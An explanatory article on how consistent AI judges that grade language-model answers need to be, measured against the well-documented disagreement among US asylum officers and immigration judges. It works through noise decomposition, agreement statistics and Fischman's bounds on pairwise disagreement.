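# How Consistent AI Evaluators Must Be, Judged Against Disagreement Among Human Adjudicators

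## What evaluator consistency means

Evaluator consistency is the degree to which evaluators, whether people or AI models, give the same verdict on the same case. Researchers have measured how much asylum judges, sentencing judges, doctors and peer reviewers disagree. AI developers pay people to grade the answers of language models and have other language models do some of the grading. They use the grades to train their models and to compare models.

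AI judges, the models used to grade answers, can give different verdicts on the same answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models the same pairs of answers fifty times and found that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common one. Those models are old, and Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so the figure is probably high for ordinary use. Reversing some verdicts doesn't necessarily make an AI judge less reliable than a person, since a court judge or a doctor reading a scan may do no better. A ranking that averages thousands of verdicts can also tolerate more inconsistency than a decision that depends on one. Comparing people with models requires shared terms and units.

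### The evaluators

Immigration judges decide whether the United States may deport a person and whether that person has a claim to stay, such as asylum. They work for the Justice Department's Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), outside the independent federal judiciary. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immigration judges* (2024), they act as the Attorney General's delegates but must use "their independent judgment and discretion" in each case. Asylum cases leave them plenty of room for judgment. According to *Asylum Outcomes*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, an applicant must have suffered persecution, or have a well-founded fear of it, because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. The judge must also find the applicant credible, and may deny asylum even to an eligible applicant as a matter of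 discretion. Appeals go to the Board of Immigration Appeals, and EOIR's *Composition of the Components* lists settling inconsistencies among immigration judges as a reason to assign an appeal to three Board members instead of one. Within a court, cases go to judges largely at random.

Developers pay human raters to score or compare AI outputs. Typically, a rater reads a question with two answers and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts the answer a rater would prefer, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters also supply the answer keys for benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) found in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* that disagreement among the people who label such tests can shift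 the measured performance of a system like ChatGPT by more than 4 percent.

AI judges replace or supplement human raters at lower cost. A developer prompts or trains a language model to choose between two answers (pairwise judging) or to score a single answer, say from 1 to 10 (pointwise judging). A language model normally draws each word from a probability distribution, so identical input can lead to different verdicts. Having the model always take the most probable word reduces this variation, but Yagubyan found that some remained, and suggests that the way the provider's servers batch and round their calculations may be responsible.

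### Bias and noise

The terms for comparing these evaluators come from *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Bias is the average error in one direction across a set of judgments. Noise is unwanted variation among judgments of the same case. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, also by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates the difference with teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots cluster away from the bullseye, so a spectator could predict where the next one will land, while a noisy team's shots are scattered.

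Scattered errors do not cancel. In the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of *Noise*, Vasant Dhar imagines two felons who both deserve five years and get three and seven. The average sentence is right and both sentences are wrong. Squaring the errors before averaging them captures this, and it gives the equation that Kahneman calls "completely trivial" and extremely important in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*:

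mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of judgments of the same case. It adds as much to the total error as an equal amount of bias.

Variation counts as noise only if someone has reason not to want it. Kahneman applies the term mainly to organisations that want their members to decide alike, and says that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. Immigration judges fit the term well, since they all act for one Attorney General. Human raters are a harder case, because whether their variation is noise depends on how the developer uses their choices. A rater who likes short answers has made no mistake, and a developer who wants to know what the public likes should want that rater's opinion. But a developer who trains a single reward model on everyone's choices is asking for a single standard, so the same variation counts as noise.

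Noise has parts of its own, and Sibony and Sunstein, in their summary of *Noise*, explain them with two criminal judges who sentence the same ten defendants. One judge may be harsher on average. That is level noise. The two may also rank the defendants differently, because the harsher judge goes easy on certain offences or the lenient one does not forgive repeat offenders. That is pattern noise. And either judge might give a different sentence to the same defendant on another day, when less tired or in less of a hurry, which is occasion noise. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial for cancer specialists, give the second identity:

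noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Occasion noise is counted as part of pattern noise, and it can be measured separately only if the same evaluator judges the same case at least twice.

A judge who refuses nearly every claim adds level noise to the court as a whole, although most people would call that judge biased. More generous colleagues offset the refusals in the average, but applicants are still treated unequally. Wahid and colleagues point out that a psychological bias produces statistical bias when everyone shares it and noise when it differs from person to person. An AI judge's preference for whichever answer comes first can also produce either one. It gives a developer a steady advantage if that developer's answer always comes first, but it scatters the verdicts if the order changes at random from run to run.

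### A worked grid

Suppose that three evaluators each score the same two cases from 1 to 10.

| Evaluator | Case 1 | Case 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 5.0 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 7.0 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Average | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

The scores for Case 1 differ from their average of 7 by −1, +1 and 0, so their variance (the mean of the squared deviations) is 0.67. The scores for Case 2 differ from their average of 6 by −2, 0 and +2, so their variance is 2.67. The total noise variance of the grid is the mean of these two variances, 1.67.

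Level noise is calculated from the right-hand column. The evaluators' averages differ from the overall average of 6.5 by −1.5, +0.5 and +1, and the mean of the squared differences is 1.17.

Pattern noise measures how far scores fall from what each evaluator would have given if evaluators differed only in leniency. Case 1 scores half a point above the overall average and Case 2 half a point below. A averages 5, so A would have given 5.5 and 4.5, but gave 6 and 4. B would have given 7.5 and 6.5, but gave 8 and 6. C would have given 8 and 7, but gave 7 and 8. Four scores are off by half a point and two by a full point, so the mean squared difference is 0.50. Adding this to the squared level noise of 1.17 gives the squared total noise of 1.67, as the identity requires. The square roots, which do not add up this way, give level noise of 1.08 points on the scale, pattern noise of 0.71 and total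 noise of 1.29.

In this invented example, leniency accounts for 70% of the noise variance. Sibony and Sunstein write that pattern noise is often the largest component in real professions.

None of this arithmetic used the correct scores, so an organisation can give the same realistic case to many of its staff and measure the spread without knowing the right answer. Kahneman calls this a noise audit. If the correct scores later turned out to be 6 and 5, the evaluators' averages would be one point too high on both cases, so bias would be 1 and mean squared error would be 1 + 1.67 = 2.67.

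The grid also doesn't show why C preferred Case 2. C may value something in it that A and B overlook, or C may have been in a generous mood and would give it a 5 next week. With a 5 in that cell, all three evaluators would put Case 1 two points above Case 2, and the pattern noise would disappear. Only asking C to rate the case again can distinguish these explanations, and repeat ratings are awkward with people because they remember their earlier answers. Dhar graded 120 student projects twice, trusting that the first grades would be too many to remember. An AI judge that starts afresh on each run has no memory of its earlier ratings, so its occasion noise is much easier to measure.

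*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) splits the verdicts of AI judges along similar lines. Its model starts from the probability p that judge j prefers a given answer on item i under condition c:

logit(p) = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ꜀ + κⱼ꜀ + ε

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The term q is the item's own pull towards that answer, a is the judge's sensitivity to that pull, and b is the judge's constant lean, which corresponds to level noise. The remainder, ε, is variation that the other terms leave unexplained. The terms δ and κ, which have no counterpart in the grid, represent the effects of deliberately changing how the item is presented, with δ common to all judges and κ specific to each. Such changes still affect recent models' verdicts. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median AI judge of 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, averaged over twelve tests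 for bias, though *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) found that newer or larger judges tend to be more stable when the text contains surface errors. Neither result measures occasion noise, which requires a rerun on identical input.

Courts never fill in such a grid, because each claim goes before one judge, but random assignment serves as a substitute. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, from TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that obtains the court records, compares it with a drug trial, in which patients are assigned to treatment groups by chance. Judges of the same court who hear enough claims receive an equivalent mix of cases, so the merits cannot explain a gap between their grant rates. Comparing grant rates therefore reveals level noise, but it reveals much less about pattern noise, because two judges who each grant 40% of claims may be granting them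 to different kinds of people.

Cases are not randomly assigned to judges everywhere. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* acknowledges that some judges hear only detained people, juveniles or a special docket. Courts in different cities also receive different applicants. GAO used statistical controls to compare judges and courts, but could not hold the merits of cases constant because EOIR's case management system does not record them.

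### Measures of agreement

For verdicts that fall into categories, such as grant and deny, the simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two evaluators give the same verdict. Pairwise disagreement is the probability that two randomly chosen evaluators decide a randomly chosen case differently. With a pass mark of 7, the evaluators in the grid agree in two of the six comparisons, so their pairwise disagreement is 67%.

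Researchers usually report an AI judge's consistency as a flip rate, the share of runs that differ from its most common verdict. If a judge picks one answer in 43 of 50 runs and the other in seven, its flip rate is 14%. The chance that two new runs disagree is higher, at 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. Comparing a flip rate with the rate at which two people disagree therefore requires converting it to this pairwise rate first.

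Percentage agreement flatters evaluators when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Immigration judges granted asylum in only 5.5% of their decisions in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Imagine two judges who never open a file and grant claims at random at that rate. They would both grant 0.3% of the time and both refuse 89.3% of the time, and so agree on about 90% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

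κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance from the two evaluators' overall verdict rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two idle judges, pₒ and pₑ are both about 0.90, so kappa is 0. Two judges who each granted half of all claims and agreed on 90% of them would have a pₑ of 0.50 and a kappa of 0.80. Under the convention in *AdversaBench* (2026), a kappa above 0.80 counts as strong agreement.

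Correcting agreement for chance can also mislead. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which covers extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, ratings of one quality were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. Nearly all the ratings fell into one category, so chance alone would have produced about as much agreement, and a few mismatches were enough to push kappa below zero. When verdicts are lopsided, a kappa near zero may mean that the evaluators are guessing, or only that the sample held too few contested cases to test them. Safety tests of AI models often have lopsided verdicts, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures.

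Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of evaluators and to ordered or numerical scales. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to the cases at random. In the grid, the squared difference between two scores averages 5 for pairs from the same case and 4.6 for all pairs of the six scores. Alpha is therefore 1 − 5/4.6, or −0.09, which means that two scores for the same case are no closer together than two scores picked at random.

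The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between cases. Yagubyan treats each run of an AI judge as a separate evaluator and uses ICC(2,1), which penalises differences in leniency and describes the reliability of a single score. Values below 0.60 conventionally count as poor to moderate. For the grid, the ICC is exactly 0 because the averages of the two cases differ by only a point, no more than pattern noise alone would tend to produce. If C had given Case 2 a 5, the ICC would be 0.67. The ICC depends on the cases as well as the evaluators, so even modest noise will give an evaluator a low ICC on a batch of near-identical answers.

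### Consistency and correctness

All these statistics compare evaluators with each other or with themselves, not with the right answer. When two evaluators disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong, so a pairwise disagreement rate of 30% implies an average error rate of at least 15%. But evaluators who agree perfectly can still be wrong. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* makes the same point about noise in court decisions, drawing on Kahneman and his co-authors.

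AI judges can be consistent and still be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a specialised grading model, the Decider, was confident and wrong. In 73 of them, the median verdict of three language models repeated the wrong answer, so using that verdict as a check would have confirmed the error. A judge can also agree with itself and be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found judges with a rerun reliability above 0.95 (Krippendorff's alpha) that were severely biased by the position of the answers. In the extreme case, a judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of zero as long as the order stayed fixed.

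Where a trustworthy answer key exists, it is better to measure accuracy directly. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa and alpha measure the wrong quantity for choosing an AI judge. Plain accuracy has the same weakness as plain agreement, since a judge that labels everything safe will score well on a test with few unsafe items. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the judge's success rates on safe and unsafe items.

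Often there is no known correct answer to check a decision against. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* notes that many medical judgments are hard to check because nobody can observe how the patient would have fared under the other treatment. Asylum grants are similar, since nobody learns what would have happened to the applicant back home. In such work the error rate cannot be measured, and disagreement gives only a lower limit for it.

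## How much asylum outcomes depend on the judge

American officials decide tens of thousands of asylum claims a year, and officials in the same building grant them at very different rates. It is harder to establish whether the difference comes from the officials or the applicants.

### Refugee Roulette

The best-known study of how asylum outcomes vary by adjudicator is *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), which gathered decisions from every level of the system: 133,000 by 884 asylum officers, 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, 126,000 by the Board of Immigration Appeals and 4,215 by the federal courts of appeals. Asylum officers work for the Department of Homeland Security and interview people who apply on their own initiative (affirmative applicants). An officer who is not persuaded usually refers the claim to an immigration judge, who hears it afresh while a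 government lawyer argues against it. People who first ask for asylum when the government is already trying to deport them (defensive applicants) go straight to a judge.

Applicants from Ethiopia and El Salvador do not have the same prospects, so comparing officials' raw grant rates would have been misleading. "Refugee Roulette" therefore included only claims from fifteen countries, each with at least 500 claims in fiscal year 2004 and a nationwide grant rate of at least 30% before either the officers or the judges. It compared each official with the average for that official's own office or court, and repeated the comparison for single nationalities where there were enough cases. It classed an official as an outlier if their grant rate was more than 50% above or below the local average. Where the average is 30%, for example, an outlier grants less than 15% or more than 45% of claims.

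The most striking results among asylum officers involved Chinese claims. In an office the department identified only as Region H, officers granted 15% of these claims on average, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 68%, and 31 of the 52 officers were outliers. One officer decided 273 Chinese claims and granted none. In Region C, the average was 72%, and only three of 42 officers were outliers. Supervisors reviewed every decision in both offices, so review alone cannot explain why officers were more consistent in Region C.

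Officers in Region C disagreed more about Indian claims, with grant rates ranging from 3% to 88%. Yet only about one in eleven of the region's officers was an outlier when claims from all countries were pooled. Officers with similar overall leniency can evidently treat particular groups of applicants very differently, and an overall grant rate hides this pattern noise.

Immigration judges differed at least as much. In each of the four largest courts, the authors took one of the two most common nationalities and compared the judges who had decided at least fifty such claims:

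| Court | Applicants | Court average | Lowest judge | Highest judge | Outliers among judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Albanian | 67% | 5% | 96% | 14% |
| San Francisco | Indian | 52% | 3% | 84% | 28% |
| Los Angeles | Chinese | 36% | 9% | 81% | 45% |
| Miami | Colombian | 30% | 5% | 88% | 50% |

There is less evidence about appeals. The Board kept no record of how its individual members voted, so nobody could compare them. The federal courts of appeals can send cases back to the Board. The Fourth Circuit (Virginia, Maryland and their neighbours) did so in 1.9% of asylum cases, and the Seventh (Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin) in 36.1%. Unusually harsh immigration judges in the Seventh Circuit don't seem to explain the difference, because the Chicago court, the only one in that circuit, granted asylum about as often as the two courts in the Fourth.

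### Later measurements

GAO's *U.S. Asylum System* (2008) used regression to control for recorded differences among applicants, rather than comparing only similar applicants. It covered October 1994 to April 2007 and the 19 courts that handled almost 90% of asylum cases. Nine factors affected the outcome, including nationality, legal representation, detention, and the judge's gender and experience. With these held constant, GAO still found that affirmative applicants in San Francisco were 12 times more likely to win asylum than those in Atlanta.

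GAO's *Variation Exists in Outcomes of Applications Across Immigration Courts and Judges* (2016) analysed 595,795 applications and estimated how a representative applicant's chances of being granted asylum would change from one court or judge to another, given average characteristics. For May 2007 to September 2014, the chances varied across courts by 29 percentage points for an affirmative application and 38 for a defensive one. Across judges, they varied by 47 and 57 points, respectively. These figures are not comparable with the others in this section, because GAO divided grants by all completed applications, including those that applicants withdrew or abandoned, rather than by grants and denials alone.

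TRAC has published grant and denial rates for individual judges since 2006, leaving out those with fewer than 100 asylum decisions. In New York in 2007, denial rates ranged from 9.5% to 91.6%. The range was just as wide in fiscal years 2019 to 2024. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) reports denial rates for that period of 3.2% to 92.6% in New York and 1.3% to 91.6% in San Francisco. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports grant rates for the six years to August 2025 of 2.6% to 92.4% in New York and 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco.

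Those are the extremes. In an earlier count, for fiscal years 2011 to 2016, TRAC found that the median applicant faced a gap of 56.8 percentage points. A typical person might have a 15% chance of asylum with one judge and a 71% chance with another. Twelve of the 48 courts had gaps under 10 points, but these courts were mostly small and decided only 8.8% of the cases.

The range of judges' denial rates in a court depends on how many judges it has as well as on how much they differ. If the rates followed a bell curve, the expected gap between highest and lowest would be about 2.3 standard deviations in a court of five judges and 4.5 in a court of fifty. Size therefore partly explains why San Francisco, with 50 judges, and New York, with 79, head TRAC's list for 2019 to 2024. But Sacramento had a range of 86 points with only eleven judges, and El Paso and Tucson, with five judges each, had ranges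 of 66 and 16 points. Miami had 34 judges and a range of only 29 points, though its most generous judge denied 68.5% of claims, and rates have little room to differ in a court that denies nearly all claims.

The same caution applies to changes in the range over time. TRAC reported that disparity in sixteen courts grew by 27% on average between fiscal years 2008–2010 and 2011–2016. The second period is twice as long as the first, so more judges would have decided enough cases to be included, and this alone would tend to widen the range.

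### Whether the applicants explain the gaps

Attributing differences in asylum outcomes to judges depends on the random assignment of claims, which both asylum offices and courts use. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues report exceptions in the courts. Some courts gave one judge the cases of unaccompanied children, returning cases generally went back to the judge who first had them, and administrators could pass over a judge with a heavy caseload. They estimate that unaccompanied minors and other special categories made up a low single-digit percentage of cases. TRAC is more cautious about recent years. It makes its argument conditional on EOIR's statement that assignment is random, and warns that specialised dockets have grown.

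Judges must also sit at the same time for random assignment to make their caseloads comparable. TRAC reports that the national grant rate fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% in August 2025. The government also dismissed dozens of judges during 2025. Six-year averages may therefore compare a judge who left early with one who started late, when grant rates were lower. This 19-point fall can widen the gap between two judges, but it cannot by itself produce a gap of 90 points.

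Raw grant rates are hard to compare between judges, most obviously because they vary by nationality. GAO found that from 2007 to 2014, affirmative grant rates were above 50% for applicants from Ethiopia, Egypt and China, and below 5% for those from Mexico, Honduras and Guatemala. Nationality cannot explain the gaps in the table above, because each row covers one nationality in one court. Claims from the same country can still vary in strength, and people from one Chinese province may settle in New York and people from another in Los Angeles, but that would explain differences between cities rather than between judges in the same court.

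Comparisons between cities are much weaker evidence because applicants were not assigned to cities at random. Judges granted 7% of Chinese claims in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues say they know of no reason why Orlando should attract so many more genuine refugees, but an unknown reason remains possible. They have a better argument about asylum offices. The most generous office granted 62% of claims from the selected countries, a rate 138% higher than the strictest office's 26%. They calculated that the difference would have been only 84% if the most generous office had heard only claims from the most successful of the five main nationalities and the strictest only claims from the least successful. The mix of nationalities therefore cannot explain the whole difference, though differences among applicants of the same nationality could still contribute.

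In the 2007 study, judges granted asylum to 45.6% of applicants who had a lawyer and 16.3% of those who did not. Some of this gap is selection, since lawyers may turn down hopeless claims. Even if one judge heard only applicants with lawyers and another only applicants without, their grant rates would differ by 29 points at those average rates, while the two Miami judges at the ends of the Colombian range were 83 points apart. Controlling for representation, as GAO did, may hide part of a judge's influence if some judges give applicants more time to find a lawyer.

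Detention is a more serious problem, because some judges hear almost only detained applicants, who have more trouble finding lawyers and evidence. Those judges could look harsh merely because of where they work. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues excluded the court in Elizabeth, New Jersey, and the judges at the Krome and Varick Street detention centres, who would otherwise have counted towards Miami and New York. About 7% of the claims in their database came from detained people. The detained claims left after these exclusions are too few to explain gaps of 70 to 90 points unless almost all of them went to a few of the remaining judges.

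Small samples distort some of the study's findings but not others. The comparison for Region H included any asylum officer with at least 25 Chinese claims. An officer with 25 claims and a true grant rate equal to the office's 15% would have about a one in four chance of counting as an outlier through luck alone. Luck therefore probably accounts for some of the 31 outliers among the 52 officers, but it would not produce that many. It also would not explain the officer who refused all 273 applicants, since the probability of that at a 15% grant rate is less than one in a billion billion.

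The evidence for the appeals courts is weaker. Seven of thirteen judges in the Sixth Circuit were outliers, but the comparison included judges with as few as 23 votes, and judges voted to send a case back only 11.4% of the time on average. An average judge with 25 votes would have had about a one in three chance of being classed as an outlier.

The outlier rule is proportional, so it allows a wider range of individual grant rates where the regional rate is high, as the paper acknowledges. In Region D, which granted 62% of claims, officers counted as outliers only if they granted less than 31% or more than 93%. In Region H, which granted 26%, they counted as outliers if they granted less than 13% or more than 39%. It is therefore unsafe to infer much from the difference between the two offices' shares of outliers, 2% and 51%. Regions A and G are a fairer comparison because their grant rates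 were similar, at 35% and 38%. Their shares of outliers were 6% and 35%.

TRAC includes judges with as few as 100 decisions, so chance may also explain some of the differences in their grant rates. If all fifty San Francisco judges had the same underlying grant rate and had each decided only 100 claims, chance would produce a range of up to about 22 points. The actual range there is 90 points. Several small courts have ranges narrower than 22 points, and sampling error may account for much of the apparent disagreement among their judges. In Miami, the judge who granted 5% of Colombian claims had decided 426, and the judge who granted 88% had decided 334, so the sampling error on each rate is under two points. When judges in the same court heard hundreds of claims from one nationality over the same years, large gaps between their grant rates are very hard to attribute to differences among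 the applicants.

### Why judges differ

Randomly assigning cases can show that outcomes depend on the judge, but not which of the judge's characteristics are responsible, because gender and career history are not randomly assigned. In the 2007 study, female judges granted 53.8% of claims and male judges 37.3%. Judges who had never worked for the immigration enforcement agencies granted 48.2%, and those with eleven or more years there granted 31.3%. Female judges were less likely to have worked in enforcement and more likely to have worked for organisations that defend immigrants or the poor, so the patterns for gender and career overlap.

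Taylor (2008), in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, criticizes this part of the study. She accepts that the study documented "eye-popping disparities" that the merits cannot explain. But she argues that it did not isolate the effect of gender, so its account of gender and ideology as causes is preliminary. She points out that political scientists usually apply more refined statistical models to much smaller sets of cases.

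The objection is partly out of date, or at least incomplete. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues report three regressions, in which gender still predicted grant rates after they controlled for work experience and other factors. The regressions don't answer Taylor's deeper point, though. She cites work by Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin, who warn that regression can mislead when male and female judges also differ in ideology, because the data may contain too few comparable men and women. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also found that among asylum officers, men granted 44% of claims and women 41%, the opposite of what one would expect if women were simply more sympathetic to refugees.

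None of this affects the finding that judges differ, but it does affect whether the difference should be called "arbitrary." The word suggests that a judge decides without reasons, and grant rates are not evidence of that. Judges in six of the twelve courts where GAO conducted interviews attributed some of the variation to their legal discretion. For example, one judge may demand documents to support credible testimony, while another may lawfully accept the testimony alone. Each can apply a standard carefully and consistently for years, and they will still reach different results. The outcome is still arbitrary for the applicant, who did not choose the judge and may be deported because of which judge was assigned.

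We also cannot tell from grant rates which judge is right. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues note that a judge who grants asylum unusually often may be deciding fairly while a strict majority lowers the average, so they reject a quota that would force every judge towards the middle.

Canadian judges who handle refugee appeals also approve them at different rates. Comparing whole countries would be less informative, because each has its own laws and receives different applicants. Applicants may also differ between Atlanta and Orlando.

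### The 58% figure

*Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (Raman, Vera and Manna, 2022) used machine learning to analyse nearly six million immigration court proceedings. It reports explaining 58.54% of the variability in decisions, a figure that appears to measure how much of an asylum decision has nothing to do with the case. It concludes that outcomes depend mostly on the political climate and the individual judge, not on the merits.

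The paper's two scores both compare a decision with decisions in "similar" cases, those with the same nationality, in the same court and in the same five-year period. The first, cohort consistency, is the average share of other judges who reached the same result in such cases. The second, partisanship, is the share of similar cases that had the opposite result under a different political climate, defined by the president's party and the state's vote in the last presidential election. The 58.54% is attributed to both scores together in the abstract, but to partisanship alone in the list of contributions.

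Neither version supports the conclusion about merits. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on the merits, so they could not compare the influence of politics or judges with that of the facts. The remaining 41% is whatever the model did not explain, not a measure of the merits.

The partisanship score is also flawed, because it can be high even when politics has no effect. Suppose a court grants 10% of a certain group's claims whichever party is in power. A claim that the court denies will score 0.10, because 10% of similar cases under the other party came out the opposite way. A claim that it grants will score 0.90, and so will look highly partisan only because grants are rare. Since the score reveals how the court decided, a model that relates such scores to decisions will show a strong connection even where politics played no part.

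Cohort consistency has a similar flaw. Suppose two judges apply the same standard and each finds that half of the Chinese claims in a given court deserve asylum. They would agree on every claim if they saw the same ones, but they see different ones, so each judge's decisions match only half of the other's and both score 0.50. The 58.54% therefore cannot be the share of applicants who would have had a different result before another judge. Estimating that share requires working out how two judges would decide the same claim.

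## What grant rates reveal about disagreement on the same case

If two judges each grant half of the asylum claims they hear, their grant rates don't show how often they would disagree on the same case. They might favour the same applicants and never disagree, favour opposite halves and always disagree, or decide by coin toss and disagree about half the time.

The gap between two judges' grant rates gives only the minimum rate at which they disagree. If one judge grants 40% of claims and another would grant 60% of the same claims, they must disagree about at least a fifth of them, but they could disagree about all of them. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, the law professor Fischman (2014) derived the range of disagreement that a given set of grant rates allows. Fischman uses "inconsistency" to mean pairwise disagreement.

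### Two judges

Take a pool of cases of which judge A would grant a share p and judge B a share q. Call the share that both would grant x. Then A alone would grant p − x and B alone would grant q − x, so

disagreement = p + q − 2x

The court's records supply p and q but not x. The overlap x cannot be larger than the smaller of the two grant rates, and at that value the disagreement is simply the gap between them. The overlap is smallest when the judges favour different people as far as possible. If p and q add up to less than 1, they need not overlap at all, and the disagreement is p + q. If they add up to more than 1, at least p + q − 1 of the cases must win before both judges, and the disagreement comes to 2 − p − q. Hence

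|p − q| ≤ disagreement ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q)

Two judges with grant rates of 20% and 35% would disagree on between 15% and 55% of cases. (The conference draft of the article gives the upper figure as 45%, which is a mistake.) If they disagreed on 15% of cases, the more generous judge would accept everyone the stricter judge accepts, plus some others. Fischman calls such judges monotonic, meaning that they differ only in where they draw the line. If they disagreed on 55%, no applicant could win before both judges.

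The US Supreme Court offers a check because its justices all vote on the same cases. From the 2000 term to the 2009 term, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Based on those rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%. Ginsburg voted in the liberal direction and Thomas didn't in 37% of cases, and the reverse happened in 4%. The total is eight points above the minimum because each case in which Thomas was the more liberal of the two must be offset by another in which Ginsburg was, to keep the gap between their rates at 33 points.

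Two justices who voted at random at these rates would have disagreed in 55% of cases, so Thomas and Ginsburg did share some sense of which cases were stronger. Their actual disagreement rate was much closer to the lower limit than the upper one, but it would be rash to assume the same of an ordinary court. Fischman remarks that 91% looks implausible here only because the justices' voting habits are so well known, and that few people know as much about how immigration judges in New York differ.

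### A whole bench

For a larger court, the natural measure is the average disagreement over all pairs of judges, which can't be lower than the average gap between their grant rates. Fischman gives the example of seven judges who would grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of the same cases. They form 21 pairs, and the average gap is 21 percentage points. Disagreement could be that low only if all seven ranked the cases in the same order, from strongest to weakest, and each stopped granting at a different point.

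The upper limit has to be calculated across all the judges at once, because three judges who give yes-or-no verdicts cannot all disagree with one another. If A differs from B and B differs from C, then A and C agree. When k of n judges would grant a case, k(n − k) pairs disagree about it. This number is largest when the judges split evenly, and its total over all cases is largest when the grants are spread as evenly as possible across them. The seven grant rates add up to 230%, so an even spread means three grants for 30% of the cases and two for the rest. Three grants produce 12 disagreeing pairs out of 21 and two produce 10, so on average at most 50.5% of pairs disagree.

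If a large bench grants an average share p of cases, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about

2p(1 − p)

Two judges who each granted cases independently at random with probability p would disagree in 2p(1 − p) of them, which is the ceiling. It is 50% when the bench grants half of all claims and falls as the grant rate approaches 0% or 100%. At 5.5%, the national grant rate for June 2026, the ceiling is only about 10%, however little the judges have in common.

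### Chinese claims in New York

Fischman applied the method to 2,593 affirmative asylum claims by Chinese applicants in the New York immigration court in 2003, so the judges' caseloads should be comparable. The sample excludes defensive claims because many of those applicants were in detention, and the court may not have assigned their cases to judges at random.

The analysis counts abandoned and withdrawn claims as not granted. Many studies drop these claims, which makes strict judges look more generous than they are, because applicants gave up more often when assigned a judge who seldom granted asylum. TRAC's published rates count only grants and denials, so they may understate the differences between judges.

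Among judges with at least 50 of the Chinese claims, grant rates were spread fairly evenly from 2% to 89%. At face value, these rates imply an average disagreement of 28.8% to 51.7%. Allowing for sampling error lowers the bottom figure to 26.6%. According to the draft, its method for handling sampling error needed correcting, but the correction should matter little compared with the uncertainty about how much the judges' grants overlap. So if the court had passed every claim to a second judge, at least a quarter of the outcomes, and perhaps half, would have changed.

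Disagreement in half of cases, the top of the range, would require judges to have no common view of which claims are strong, and most people believe they have one. Fischman answers that judges might agree on the ranking of all possible disputes but not on the ranking of those that reach them. In ordinary litigation, parties settle the clear cases before trial and leave the close ones, on which judges may split in any direction. Asylum claims aren't settled, but asylum officers filter them in a similar way by approving the most persuasive affirmative applications and referring the rest to court. However, this removes only strong claims. Hopeless ones still reach court, and judges presumably agree about many of those. A disagreement rate as high as half therefore seems unlikely, although the grant rates don't rule it out.

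Sorting cases by type can narrow the range of possible disagreement. For example, suppose half of a court's applicants come from one country and half from another. Judge A grants 80% of claims from the first country and 20% from the second, and judge B does the reverse. Each grants 50% overall, so from those rates alone they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 100% of claims. But within each country their rates are 60 points apart, so they must disagree on at least 60% of all claims. Asylum officers in Region C showed a similar pattern. Their overall grant rates were similar, but they differed widely from one another in how they treated Indian applicants. Sorting never widens the range, but it helps only if the court has recorded the features on which the judges differ.

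### Error and indeterminacy

If judges disagree, some of them may be wrong. How many are wrong depends on how often the law requires a particular result, which legal philosophers have debated for a century. Some hold that every case has a right answer, and others that judges are usually free to choose. Without trying to settle the debate, Fischman calculates the minimum possible error at each indeterminacy rate, which is the share of cases in which the law permits either result.

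Suppose the law requires a grant in 20% of cases and a refusal in 60%, and leaves the other 20% to the judge. A judge who makes no mistakes will grant between 20% and 40%. One who grants 50% must be wrong in at least 10% of cases, and so must one who grants only 10%. Nobody knows the true shares, but a researcher can try every combination and use the one that implies the fewest mistakes by the judges.

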